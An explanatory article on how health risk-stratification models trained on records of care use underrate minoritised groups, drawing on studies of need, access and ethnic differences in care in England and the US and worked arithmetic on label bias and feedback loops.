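# Why health risk models trained on complete data can still underserve minoritised groups

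## What does a risk score predict, and what would complete data be?

Many health services use statistical models to estimate which patients are likely to become seriously ill, be admitted to hospital or receive expensive treatment, so that staff can offer them extra care beforehand. This is usually called risk stratification, which means ranking or grouping a population by predicted risk to decide who is offered the extra care. NHS England's *Integrated care boards (ICBs) and risk stratification* describes it as a way to identify high-risk patients whom a GP could probably help by intervening early.

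These models are often trained on very large datasets, some covering every person registered with a GP in a region. Even when nobody is missing from the data and the arithmetic is correct, a model can rank one group too low. People in that group then get lower scores than others who are just as ill, and fewer of them get the extra care. This can happen because the data record the care people received, and equally ill people can receive quite different amounts of it.

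### From old records to an offer of care

Suppose that analysts want to predict emergency hospital admissions using past records from 2024 and 2025. The 2024 records supply the *features*, the information the model uses to make its prediction, such as age, diagnoses, prescriptions and visits to A&E. The 2025 records supply the *label*, the outcome the model learns to predict, which here is whether a person had an emergency admission that year. Training searches for the weights on the 2024 features that best reproduce the 2025 labels across the whole population. The analysts then enter each person's 2025 features into the trained model to get a risk score for 2026, before that year's admissions are known.

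*Risk stratification*, the Health Economics Unit's how-to guide for the NHS, describes how a data science team at the NHS commissioning group for Cheshire tried to predict which patients would have an emergency admission in the following 12 months. The team started with more than 2,000 variables and repeatedly dropped the least important one until about 100 remained. Its final model was a generalised linear model, which in essence multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results.

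A risk score affects a patient's care only when somebody sets a threshold and decides what to offer the people above it. In one of the guide's worked examples, a practice with 5,000 patients gives the intervention to the 2% with the highest scores, or 100 people. The threshold depends on how many people the service can look after as well as on how ill they are. When the number of places is fixed, the order of the scores matters most. A patient whose score is too low loses a place to somebody else, who may be less ill.

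In England, this work runs through integrated care boards (ICBs), the NHS bodies that plan services for an area. South Yorkshire ICB's *Risk Stratification* describes how the board links national datasets to GP records through each patient's NHS Number and applies an algorithm to produce the scores. According to NHS England, outside suppliers support the boards and return the details of at-risk patients to the GP for follow-up.

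One could instead ask doctors to name the patients they worry about. The Health Economics Unit points out that doctors cannot name patients they never see, whereas a model scores everyone on the list. That is an advantage, but the model has to score those unseen patients from nearly empty records.

### What the common labels measure

NHS England gives diabetes, heart disease and unplanned hospital admission as examples of what the tools predict. Its 2025/26 neighbourhood health guidelines move closer to predicting use of care itself. In them, it asks each board to link person-level data from general practice, hospitals, community and mental health services, social care and public health, then stratify the population by "complexity and forecasted resource use".

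The UK government's *Neighbourhood health framework* (2026) also promises GPs incentives to manage their population's health proactively, using methods that include risk stratification. NHS England has turned to a single risk stratification tool for frailty, according to HTN's *NHSE publishes best practice guide for frailty pathways* (2026). In Digital Health's *NHS population health analytics supporting early intervention*, the supplier Graphnet Health says that its platforms stratify almost nine million patients, close to one in six in England, using Johns Hopkins University's ACG System.

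In the United States a typical use is choosing patients for care-management programmes, which give extra support to people with complex illness. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, describe models that steer referrals to such programmes for millions of patients. Some developers train these models to predict what each patient will cost, on the reasoning that future cost stands in for future need. (One cost-trained model of this kind became the subject of a well-known audit of how it ranked Black patients.)

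The common labels are cost, emergency admission and a new diagnosis, all of which measure illness only indirectly. A cost arises only when somebody provides care and puts a price on it. An emergency admission happens only if the patient reaches the hospital and a doctor decides to admit them. It is probably tied more closely to illness than cost is, since people can put off a routine appointment more easily than emergency care, but it also depends on what care the person had in the months before. A diagnosis requires a consultation, often a test, and an entry in the record.

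Chen and colleagues give reasons for caution even about diagnosis, which looks like the safest of these. Women can have different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart) than men and get care later as a result, so sex may skew labels drawn from clinical notes. Providers also enter diagnosis codes for billing rather than research. If a record has no code for a disease, the person may not have it, or it may be undiagnosed.

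### Need, demand and use

*Need* is the care that a person's state of health calls for, whether or not the person receives it. *Use* is the care a person receives that leaves a record, such as visits, admissions, prescriptions and costs. *Access* is how easily a person can get the care they need. Money, distance, time, language, trust and the way staff treat people all affect access. *Unmet need* is need that has not led to care, so it leaves little or no trace in records of use.

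"Need" is the hardest of these terms to define. Bradshaw (1972), in *A taxonomy of social need*, found that administrators and researchers used it in four ways. Normative need is what an expert judges a person to need, compared with some desirable standard. Felt need is what people say they want when asked. Expressed need, or demand, is felt need that a person has acted on by asking for the service. People have comparative need if they do not receive a service that others with the same characteristics receive.

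Bradshaw then worked through how these kinds of need can overlap. In one combination, experts recognise the need, the person feels it, and similar people already receive the service, yet the person does not ask for it. Bradshaw's explanations were stigma, distance, charges, off-putting administrative procedures and not knowing that the service exists. This person will not appear in records of use or on a waiting list, which counts only people who have asked. Health services commonly used waiting lists to measure unmet need, but Bradshaw thought them a poor measure, especially for disease that has not yet caused symptoms.

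Need as defined above is closest to Bradshaw's normative need. The difficulty, as Bradshaw saw, is that experts disagree, standards change, and "X is in need" is partly a value judgement even when it looks like a plain fact. Risk stratification is closer to comparative need. Bradshaw's example was a register of babies at risk, which some local health authorities compiled from conditions associated with handicap in the past, such as a forceps delivery or an older mother. A risk model does something similar with many more characteristics. But if those characteristics are past visits and prescriptions, a person who has had no visits will not resemble the people who get the service, however ill that person is.

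The standard framework for explaining why equally ill people use different amounts of care comes from *Societal and Individual Determinants of Medical Care Utilization in the United States* (Andersen and Newman, 1973). It divides the individual influences on use into three groups. Predisposing factors exist before any particular illness and make a person more or less inclined to seek care; they include age, sex, education, race, and beliefs about doctors and disease. Enabling factors are the means of getting care, such as income, insurance, a regular doctor and the supply of clinics nearby. The last group is illness level, both as the person perceives it and as a clinician evaluates it. Illness is the most immediate cause of use in this scheme, which helps explain why use is such a tempting substitute for need, but other factors always contribute too.

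Andersen and Newman also used the framework to describe a fair distribution of care, in which people would receive different amounts. Illness would influence use as much as possible, along with age, sex and marital status, because these track physical need. Education, race, beliefs, income and local supply would influence it as little as possible. Records of use are therefore a good guide to need to the extent that care is already distributed in this way.

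Many people in *minoritised groups* are among those for whom this condition is most likely to fail. A minoritised group is one that is disadvantaged by how society treats it, whatever its size, so an ethnic group that makes up half of a city district can still be minoritised. Minoritised ethnic groups are the main case here, but the same reasoning applies wherever equally ill people use care differently, as they may when some live a long way from the nearest doctor.

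### Three meanings of "complete"

A health dataset may be called complete in three senses. Completeness of people means that it covers every person in the population. Completeness of contacts means that it holds every contact those people had with the health service, with no appointments or prescriptions missing. Completeness of need means that it shows every need those people had. A service can achieve the first two through better administration and still be far from the third.

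Two invented patients, A and B, belong to the same practice and have equally severe heart failure. A tells the GP about being breathless, has a scan, gets a diagnosis, and over the year has six GP visits, two outpatient appointments and a monthly prescription. B is just as breathless, but the practice takes bookings when B is at work, and on the last visit B struggled to follow the doctor's English and left feeling like a nuisance. B goes once that year, for a vaccination. The dataset includes both patients and every contact they had, but it has no record of B's heart failure. If the label is next year's cost, the model will give B a low score because B's features look like those of a healthy person, and B's low cost will seem to confirm that score.

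The Health Foundation's *How can the NHS make the most of risk prediction tools?* (2019) notes that hospitals collect information on outpatient appointments mainly to receive payment, and that differences in how people access care leave "an incomplete picture of health need".

Completeness of need would require a measure of illness that does not depend on the patient seeking care. Andersen and Newman thought the ideal was a physical examination of each individual, but conceded that this was expensive and often impractical. In the national survey they drew on, which covered 3,880 families in early 1971, people instead reported their symptoms, and a panel of physicians rated how likely each symptom was to need care at each age. Gelberg, Andersen and Leake (2000), in *The Behavioral Model for Vulnerable Populations*, came nearer to the ideal on a small scale. They interviewed 363 homeless adults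 and had them examined for four conditions, including high blood pressure and poor vision, so they could compare who had a condition with who got care for it. Routine records seldom allow that comparison. Even a full examination would not settle Bradshaw's question of whose standard of need to apply, so completeness of need can only be approximated.

Completeness also differs from *representativeness*. Data are representative when each group appears in the same proportion as in the population served. Unrepresentative data can be a serious problem. Chen and colleagues mention a model for acute kidney injury trained on data from 703,782 adults, only 6.38% of whom were female. A dataset that includes everybody in the population is automatically representative, but adding more people like B does not put their heart failure on record.

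### Proxies, and what the usual measures compare

A *proxy* is a recorded quantity used in place of one that nobody measured, as cost is used in place of need. Every proxy is wrong about some individuals, but that alone need not harm any group. If missed care struck people at random, the label would be noisy, but the errors would tend to even out between groups. *Label bias* is a systematic difference between the recorded label and the outcome that matters, and it varies between groups. This variation matters because patients would keep the same order if everyone's recorded cost fell short of their need by the same proportion, but the order changes if the shortfall is larger in B's group than in A's.

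*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's predictions and the observed values among people with the same score. If a model predicts a cost of £3,000 for each of a thousand people, and they cost about £3,000 on average, it is well calibrated at that score. Analysts can also make this comparison separately for each group.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. In an example from the Health Economics Unit, 200 of 1,000 people meet the criteria for being at risk. The model flags 323 people, including 178 of the 200, so its sensitivity is 89%. Only 55% of those it flags are true cases. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the 200 but also produce more false alarms.

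In routine use, both measures take the outcome from the label. If the label is a recorded diagnosis of heart failure, A counts as a case the model should have identified. B does not, so a low score for B counts as a correct prediction.

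## How does use of care differ between groups with the same illness?

Anyone can have an illness that leaves no record, as patient B does. Unrecorded illness puts a whole group at a disadvantage if its members tend to use less care, or a different kind of care, than equally ill people in other groups. Studies in England and the United States often find such differences, but minoritised groups do not always use less care. Several use less planned care and more emergency care. Some see a GP at least as often as the majority but still receive fewer diagnoses.

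### Why raw averages mislead

A group's share of health spending depends on its age and level of illness, as well as on the care its members get at a given level of illness. AARP, the US organisation for older people, reports that African Americans were 12% of the population and received 11% of health spending, while Hispanic people were 18% of the population and also received 11%. Care for older people costs more, so a young group should receive less than its population share, and a group with more illness should receive more. The near-parity for African Americans therefore doesn't show that they get equal care for the same level of illness.

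In *Prescription Drug Utilization and Spending by Race, Ethnicity, Payer, Health Condition*, Sahu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found that Asian and Pacific Islander people in the US filled fewer prescriptions per head than average in 2019. But for the 52 conditions with estimates of how many people were ill, this group filled more prescriptions per case than average, so the low total seems to reflect less disease. Black people had above-average spending per head on the same conditions because more of them were ill, but they filled substantially fewer prescriptions per case. The researchers estimated the number of cases from death rates. If a group's patients die sooner from the same disease, this method could count too many cases and exaggerate the shortfall.

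Raw rates can also make access look better than it is. In 2012–13, about 1,700 per 100,000 Black Caribbean people in England used the NHS talking therapies service, compared with about 1,300 per 100,000 White British people. These rates don't adjust for how many people in each group were mentally ill, as Kapadia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ethnic Inequalities in Healthcare*, a review for the NHS Race and Health Observatory. The service also had no recorded ethnicity for 30% of the people in the data.

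To hold illness constant, researchers can ask people to rate their own health, compare people who share a diagnosis, follow people from the same first symptom, or send a nurse to take measurements. Comparing people who share a diagnosis is the easiest method to use with routine records, but it leaves out everyone whose illness is undiagnosed. It will probably understate the shortfall in care use in a group with a lot of undiagnosed illness.

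### The United States: fewer clinic visits, more hospital care

*US Health Care Spending by Race and Ethnicity, 2002-2016* (Dieleman, Murray and colleagues, 2021) combined survey data on 7.3 million visits, admissions and prescriptions. It estimated that average age-adjusted spending in 2016 was $8,141 for White people, $7,361 for Black people, $6,025 for Hispanic people, and $4,692 for Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people.

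Total spending for Black people was only about 10% below the total for White people, but it was split quite differently among types of care. Spending on ambulatory care (care without a hospital stay) was 26% below the national average for Black people and 15% above it for White people. For Black people, spending was 19% above average on inpatient care and 12% above average on emergency departments. For Hispanic people, spending was 33% below average on ambulatory care and, as Healthcare Finance News reports from the same study, 26% below average on prescriptions. Emergency spending for American Indian and Alaska Native people was an estimated 90% above average, but the uncertainty interval ran from 11% to 165%.

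Differences in spending between groups seem to reflect how much care people use more than what it costs. Dieleman and colleagues separated the number of services people used from the price of each one, and all 18 statistically significant differences in spending matched differences in use. The differences remained after they adjusted for how much disease each group had.

A second US analysis, *Trends in Health Care Use Among Black and White Persons* (Dickman, Gaffney and colleagues, 2022), used 29 national surveys covering about 600,000 people between 1963 and 2019. In 2014–2019, Black people made 2.63 fewer ambulatory visits a year than White people of the same age and sex, and their care cost $992 less. They made slightly more emergency visits and spent slightly more days in hospital. When the analysis also adjusted for self-rated health, to hold illness constant, the gaps in use became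 slightly larger.

Some of this spending gap could come from White patients getting care they do not need. The highest estimate cited by Dickman and colleagues is that such care makes up about 10% of US health spending. That could explain about half of the gap, but only if White patients received all of it. In other studies, Black and Hispanic patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, got some low-value services more often than White patients did.

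Minoritised groups with the same disease also differ from one another in their use of care. *Racial and ethnic disparities in diabetes-related healthcare service use* compares the odds that US patients with diabetes completed all their recommended annual clinical care. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) Hispanic patients had one-tenth the odds of White patients in a model that also included insurance and having a regular provider. Black patients had practically the same odds as White patients.

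### England: general practice, specialists and emergencies

In England, where seeing a GP is free, the gap in GP visits often disappears or reverses. *Ethnic inequalities in access to and outcomes of healthcare*, by Nazroo, Falaschetti and colleagues, analysed four national health surveys from 1998 to 2004. The adjusted odds of having seen a GP in the previous two weeks were 29% higher for Indian people than for White people, 32% higher for Pakistani people and 35% higher for Bangladeshi people. But Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese people were less likely than White people to have been to hospital as an outpatient or day patient, while Caribbean people were more likely. Adjusting for self-rated health and long-standing illness narrowed the differences in GP visits and widened most of those in hospital visits.

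These surveys also came unusually close to measuring illness independently of care, because nurses took blood pressure readings and blood samples that could identify undiagnosed high blood pressure, raised cholesterol and diabetes. Caribbean people with high blood pressure were less likely than White people to be undiagnosed, and South Asian people with raised cholesterol were more likely to have it under control. Pakistani people with diabetes did worse. Response rates for blood samples were low and the data are now old, but this is good evidence that minoritised groups do not always have more undiagnosed illness. The NHS seems to have provided fairly close to equal care for conditions that GPs manage.

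More recent findings on breathlessness, a less straightforward complaint, are worse. *Ethnic differences in healthcare utilisation and diagnosis after first presentation with breathlessness* (Sathanapally, Karsanji and colleagues, 2026) followed 88,857 adults in England from the first time a GP recorded that they were breathless. The study excluded people already diagnosed with heart failure or any of several chronic lung diseases, and adjusted for age, sex, deprivation and existing long-term conditions.

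| Outcome within 24 months, relative to White patients | South Asian patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of GP consultations | 13% higher | 5% lower |
| Rate of routine specialist referrals | 10% higher | no clear difference |
| Rate of unplanned hospital admissions | 34% higher | 33% higher |
| Odds of a diagnosis that could explain the breathlessness | 18% lower | 22% lower |

Among patients who first reported breathlessness, South Asian patients saw the GP more often and got more referrals than White patients, but they were less likely to get a diagnosis and more likely to end up in hospital unexpectedly. Their access to care would look good if judged by visits alone. However, the two groups may not have been equally ill. The study did not measure how severe the breathlessness was or adjust for smoking, and 74% of the South Asian patients had never smoked, compared with 38%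 of the White patients. Some of the missing diagnoses may therefore be smoking-related diseases that the South Asian patients did not have, although less smoking would not explain their extra admissions.

The contrast between planned and emergency care is sharper in mental health. Kapadia and colleagues describe a UK-wide study by Das-Munshi and colleagues of people with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder. The odds that services had ever offered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy, were about a quarter lower for Black and Asian patients than for White British patients. Halvorsrud and colleagues, also cited in the review, pooled 33 UK studies and found that the odds of compulsory admission were about three times as high for Black people as for White people. Black people were also more likely to have had contact with the police beforehand and less likely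 to have reached the ward through a GP.

Population surveys, which include people no service has seen, show the same pattern. *Addressing Racial and Ethnic Inequity in Data-driven Health Technologies* (O'Brien, Van Dael and colleagues) cites the 2014 Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, in which Black men had the most severe symptoms on average but were the least likely to receive treatment.

Use of care can also differ widely between groups that official statistics often combine. Kapadia and colleagues analysed survey data from 2000 and found that, after adjusting for mental illness, Pakistani and Bangladeshi women had about a quarter of White women's odds of using mental health services. They found no such difference for Indian or Black Caribbean women. However, research on more than 500 adults in London found no ethnic difference in how long people had psychosis before treatment.

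Emergency care shows some of the largest differences. *Ethnic Inequalities in Healthcare Use and Care Quality* (Hayanga, Stafford and Bécares, 2021) describes a national study by Wijlaars and colleagues of 763,199 people aged 10 to 24. Among those with long-term conditions, the rate of emergency admission, adjusted for deprivation, was about two and a half times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 13% higher for Asian patients than for White patients. More severe disease or poorer management before the emergency could account for part of this, but admission figures cannot separate the two.

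### What stops people getting care

In the United States, income and type of insurance explain very little of the gap in ambulatory visits between Black and White people. Dickman and colleagues found that these two factors accounted for 88% of the Black–White gap in emergency visits and 94% of the gap in hospital days, but only 0.1% of the gap in ambulatory visits. Among working-age adults on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, Black people still made 4.87 fewer ambulatory visits a year than White people. The analysis included only whether people had private, public or no insurance, not whether nearby doctors accepted their plans.

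English dentistry offers a rough comparison, since adults usually pay for it but not for GP visits. Nazroo and colleagues found that all the minority groups they studied were less likely than White people to have dental check-ups, including those that saw GPs more often. Fees may be the reason, though they note that it can also be hard to find an NHS dentist.

Free care still takes time to arrange. In a December 2025 poll described in Clinical Services Journal's *Half of the public avoided contacting their GP about a health concern*, 48% of people had delayed or avoided contacting their practice in the past year, and three in ten did not expect a suitable appointment. The poll covered the whole public, but inflexible booking will be harder on people who cannot take calls at work.

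Four of the studies in Kapadia and colleagues' review cite language and a lack of interpreters as barriers to mental health care. Some patients found interpreters unreliable or worried that they would break confidentiality. These are mostly small interview studies, one with eight participants and another with seven, so they can show how language keeps people away but not how often. *Emergency Department Utilization by Race, Ethnicity, Language, and Medicaid Status* found that emergency department use among adults in a single US health plan varied substantially by race and ethnicity but hardly at all by preferred language. Language may matter more for booking a routine appointment than for going to an emergency department.

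People in England normally have to register with a practice before they can see its GPs regularly, which can be difficult for those who move often or have recently arrived. There is little evidence on how much this matters. Hayanga and colleagues cite research showing that new migrants use less care than people born in the UK, but this is partly because the migrants are younger and healthier. People who never register are missing from GP data entirely, rather than being included with some of their needs unrecorded.

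Use of care also depends on supply, because some people ask for care and then wait for it. Nuffield Trust's *Analysis reveals ‘hugely concerning’ disparities in waiting times between different patient groups* (2024) reports that young Black people wait longer in A&E, and that a much larger share of people in the poorest areas report being on a waiting list for planned treatment. Deprivation and ethnicity overlap. In the breathlessness study, 39% of Black patients lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with 16% of White patients.

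When the supply of planned hospital care fell suddenly during the pandemic, Asian people's use of it fell much more than White people's, according to NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Pandemic worsened ethnic disparities in hospital care*. HFMA's *Ethnic inequalities and the elective backlog* explains that the researchers standardised treatment rates for age and sex. This does not account for differences in illness, but such differences seem unlikely to explain so abrupt a change.

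The NHS Race and Health Observatory surveyed more than 2,680 people about primary care in 2022. Almost half (49%) said that providers had discriminated against them because of a personal characteristic, according to Pulse Today's *Patients experiencing ‘deeply concerning’ levels of discrimination in primary care*. Only 55% trusted primary care to meet their needs most or all of the time, according to Pharmacy Business' *Survey reveals alarming rates of ethnic discrimination in NHS primary care*. People with bad experiences may be more likely to respond, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

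A 2017 analysis by Ben and colleagues, cited by Hayanga and colleagues, pooled studies of self-reported racism and found that people who had experienced it were two to three times as likely to report reduced trust in health systems and professionals. It is less certain that distrust reduces use of care. People often say in interviews that it does, but Kapadia and colleagues report a survey in South East London which found that people who expected discrimination used mental health services more. People who use services often may expect discrimination because they have had more chances to encounter it.

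### The Oakland trial

Randomised trials can separate the effect of distrust from other differences between patients better than surveys can. For *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Alsan, Garrick and Graziani recruited more than 1,300 Black men in Oakland, California, mostly at barbershops, and invited them to a free health check. About half (637) came to the clinic, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of 14 male doctors, six Black and eight non-Black.

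Each man first saw a photograph of his doctor on a tablet and chose which preventive services he wanted. The services included blood pressure and body mass index measurements, and diabetes and cholesterol tests that needed a blood sample. He then met the doctor and could change his mind.

Before the meeting, men in both groups chose a similar number of services. After it, those with a Black doctor were more likely to accept each service, and the difference was largest for the blood tests. Take-up was about 20 percentage points higher for the diabetes test and about 26 points higher for the cholesterol test, relative increases of roughly 50% and 70%. The effect was strongest among men who mistrusted the medical system. The researchers estimated that Black doctors could reduce the gap in cardiovascular deaths between Black and White men by 19%.

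Because the services were free and the men were randomly assigned to doctors, neither cost nor differences between the men can easily explain the result. The photograph alone made little difference, so something in the conversation seems to have mattered. But with only 14 doctors, the personal skills of a few could have affected the result. The trial also tested a single offer of preventive care in one city, so the estimate for deaths depends on the effect lasting for years and applying elsewhere.

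### Could lower use be a preference?

Some groups may use less care because they want less of it. A well-informed person may reasonably turn down a test or a drug, and people differ in how they weigh side effects, religious beliefs or help from family. If these choices vary between groups, equal use would be the wrong goal, and calling every difference unmet need would ignore what patients want.

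*Unequal Treatment* (2003), the US Institute of Medicine's report to Congress on racial and ethnic differences in care, defined a disparity as a difference in the quality of care that is not due to access-related factors, clinical need, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of treatment. The report therefore did not count differences due to preferences as disparities, whereas Andersen and Newman in 1973 had put beliefs about medicine among the influences that a fair system would keep as small as possible. The Institute's definition is also too narrow for judging records of use, because it excludes differences in access, which distort those records.

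Patient preference does not explain the evidence well on its own. The Institute found that minority patients were somewhat more likely to refuse treatment, but that the differences were generally small and did not account for the gaps in care. A wish for less care would not explain why South Asian patients with breathlessness saw GPs more often but received fewer diagnoses. Preferences also do not usually change as fast as use of care has. According to Dickman and colleagues, US health spending per head was 1.96 times as high for White people as for Black people in the 1960s, and 1.26 times as high by the 1970s. In between, the country introduced Medicare and Medicaid and outlawed segregation in health facilities.

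Health services can also influence patients' preferences. In two of the studies that Kapadia and colleagues reviewed, young Black men avoided mental health services because they knew about injustices that Black people had suffered there. Their preference was quite possibly sensible, but the services had helped to create it. If such choices did not count towards a disparity, a service could reduce its measured disparity by treating people so badly that they stopped coming. Preferences can also change quickly, as they did in Oakland, where many of the men accepted a blood test they had not chosen a few minutes earlier.

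People may refuse care for reasons other than mistreatment. A fairer test of what they want would be whether they would accept the care if they understood it, could afford it and trusted the person offering it. Records of use cannot show this, because someone who declined care after a good conversation about it looks the same in them as someone who never had that conversation. For a programme that offers extra support, the practical answer is to offer it to people who are ill and let them decide.

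## How does lower use of care become a lower risk score?

Simple arithmetic shows how a model trained on use of care scores patient B, and a whole group in B's position, too low.

### The model learns average use

Give each person a need, *N*, measured as the yearly cost of the care that their health calls for. Their recorded use, *U*, is then

*U* = *a* × *N*

where *a* is their group's access. If *a* is 1, people get all the care they need, and if it is 0.75, they get three quarters of it. This is a big simplification, because access varies within groups and between kinds of care, and some people get care they do not need. But one number per group is enough to produce the error.

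Training usually looks for the predictions with the smallest average squared error, meaning the difference between prediction and label, multiplied by itself. For people who share the same features, the best single prediction by this standard is the average of their labels. As the data grow, the score from a flexible enough model therefore settles on

score = average of *a* × *N* among people with the same features.

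Adding people makes this estimate more precise without changing what the model estimates. Suppose yearly costs among similar people have a standard deviation of £5,000. The standard error of their average cost is then £500 for 100 people and £5 for a million. But if these people each need £8,000 of care and get three quarters of it, the average approaches £6,000 as more people are added. The £2,000 of care they don't get is missing from every record, so adding records cannot reveal it.

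### Two people with the same illness

Patients A and B from the earlier example now stand for two groups, with *a* = 1 in group A and *a* = 0.75 in group B. Everyone's need stays the same from year to year, and the model's only feature is last year's use. Someone in either group who used £6,000 of care last year will use £6,000 again, so the model learns to predict £6,000 for them. The programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least £7,000.

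A person in group A qualifies with a need of £7,000. A person in group B qualifies only with a need of about £9,333, because three quarters of £9,333 is £7,000. When need falls between those two figures, the programme admits people from group A and turns away equally ill people from group B. If the number of places is fixed instead, a person in group B with a need of £8,000 scores £6,000 and ranks behind a person in group A whose need and score are both £6,500.

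Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal this. People who score £7,000 go on to cost £7,000 in both groups, so the scores are perfectly calibrated for use of care. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment proposed by Chouldechova and colleagues in which one asks what would still be wrong if a model predicted its label without error. The model here already does so, and patient B's score is still a quarter below patient A's.

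The same can happen in less tidy conditions. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision tools before deployment, credits Paulus and Kent with showing that a model can be calibrated within each group and still give low scores to the groups with the most unmet need. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite a US care-management score that roughly matched costs across racial groups but understated how ill Black patients were.

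### The features have to reveal access

Suppose the label is still biased, but the model's one feature is now true need, because doctors have examined everyone. The model has no information about group, and the groups are equal in size. Among people with a need of £8,000, half used £8,000 of care and half used £6,000. The average is £7,000, so patients A and B both score £7,000 and both get in.

Every score is now 12.5% below the person's need, but people are ranked correctly, and the service could make up for the shortfall by lowering its threshold. Although the label is as biased as before, equally ill people now get the same score because the feature contains no information about who has poor access.

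The size of group B would not change the order either. If the group made up a tenth of the population instead of half, patients A and B would both score £7,800.

This fairer model looks worse in a routine check of predicted against actual costs. Among people who score £7,000, those in group A cost £8,000 and those in group B cost £6,000, so the model underpredicts costs for group A and overpredicts them for group B. An analyst relying on this check would prefer the model that turned patient B away.

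A biased label gives equally ill people different risk scores only when the label depends on access to care as well as need, and the features carry some information about access. Health records usually meet both conditions. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warned that both labels and features in health data are measured imperfectly, so models can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) used data on 134,513 people in the US and found that access affects both the reliability of records and the accuracy of labels.

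Correcting the label would remove this error but might leave another. Suppose the label were true need and the only feature were last year's use. A person who used £6,000 of care could be someone in group A who needs £6,000 or someone in group B who needs £8,000, and the model would predict a figure in between. The person in group B would still score too low, this time because both people have the same recorded use.

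### More features can make the score worse

Many developers give a model every feature they have, assuming that useless ones will have little effect. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that this can make predictions worse when the label is a proxy. In the examined population above, for example, the model without group as a feature underestimates the need of patients A and B by £1,000 each. If analysts add group, patient A's score rises to £8,000, which is correct, and patient B's falls to £6,000, which is £2,000 too low. The model now predicts use perfectly, but its average squared error for need has doubled.

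The danger is greatest when a feature points one way for the proxy and the other way for the true outcome, among people who are otherwise alike. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with arrests, which US courts use as a proxy for offending. Imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. But they are also more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests raises their score when it should lower it. (This assumes that where people live has little effect on how much they offend.)

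If two patients made the same number of visits last year, the one with poor access to care is probably more ill, because those visits were harder to get. But that patient may well make fewer visits next year, and a model trained to predict visits will therefore give them a lower risk score.

None of this applies if the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that extra features generally help in that case.

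### Deleting ethnicity is not enough

The only feature in the model that excluded patient B was last year's use of care, so a rule against using ethnicity would not have changed the result.

A real dataset contains many more clues about access to care, such as missed appointments, a request for an interpreter or a distant postcode, and combinations of these can be especially informative. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) names insurance, earlier emergency visits, access to primary care and unstable housing as features that can help to predict a patient's future care but can also encode inequity. Some of these are hard to leave out of a model, since an earlier emergency visit is often a sign of serious illness too.

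Removing ethnicity from a model can also remove information about need. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) built models of diabetes risk from a US national survey of 18,000 adults. Everyone surveyed had a blood test, so the data included cases of diabetes that doctors had missed. When the model used age and body mass index but left out race and ethnicity, Asian people with a predicted risk of 1.15% had an actual rate close to 2%. With screening recommended above 1.5%, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a test they could expect to benefit from. Adding race and ethnicity to the model corrected the scores.

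It did so only because the label was sound. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then trained a model on whether a doctor had ever diagnosed diabetes, again with race and ethnicity among the features. It underestimated the true risk in every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. They suggest that unequal access to doctors is part of the reason. With a label like this, including ethnicity raises the scores of groups with more disease but also lowers the scores of groups whose disease doctors miss more often, and the model cannot separate the two effects.

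### Emergency admissions can reverse the error

Some labels can rise when access to care falls. The breathlessness study found that some groups that get less planned care have more emergency admissions, so a model trained to predict those admissions may score them higher than equally ill people in other groups.

Suppose that, among people with equally severe heart failure, those in group A have a 15% chance of an emergency admission and those in group B have a 20% chance, because nobody adjusts group B's medicines in time. If the model's features reveal access to care, a patient in group B will get a higher score than an equally ill patient in group A. Whether this is an error depends on what the score is for. It overstates the group B patient's relative illness if it is used to measure how ill people are today, but it may be quite right as a guide to preventing admissions, since that patient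 is more likely to end up in hospital and may have more to gain from better planned care.

A label of total cost mixes the two effects. Suppose patient A's £8,000 of care consists of £6,000 of planned care and £2,000 of emergency care. Patient B gets three quarters as much planned care, worth £4,500, and a third more emergency care, worth about £2,667. Patient B's total of £7,167 is about 10% below patient A's, and both would pass the £7,000 threshold. Yet patient B would be 25% below patient A on a label of planned care alone and 33% above on a label of emergency care alone. A small gap in total cost is therefore weak evidence that two groups get similar care.

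The reversal isn't guaranteed. People who live far from a hospital, or who distrust it, may also have fewer emergency admissions than expected for how ill they are. Determining the direction of the error requires evidence about the particular group and label.

### Refused help enters the next round of training

Populations and treatments change, so health services retrain their models from time to time. By then the new data include the effects of the old scores.

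Patients A and B each have a need of £8,000, but their scores are £8,000 and £6,000, so the programme admits patient A and refuses patient B. Guerdan and colleagues note that enrolling somebody in a treatment programme can raise their recorded costs while improving their health. If this programme adds £1,000 of visits, patient A's recorded use rises to £9,000 while patient B's stays at £6,000, and retraining the model widens the gap between their scores from £2,000 to £3,000.

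The refusal affects both this year's label and next year's feature, because the label is reused as a feature. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works on predictions that alter what they predict, distinguishes an outcome feedback loop, in which a decision changes the label, from a feature feedback loop, in which it changes a feature. Both occur here. The gap does not necessarily keep growing, and in this example it stops at £3,000 as long as patient A keeps getting the same help.

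Help that prevents illness can have the opposite effect and lower a patient's later risk score. If the programme prevents £2,500 of patient A's hospital costs, and its own cost does not count towards the label, patient A's recorded use falls to £5,500. That is below patient B's £6,000, so the retrained model would score patient A as no longer needing the help that is keeping those costs down.

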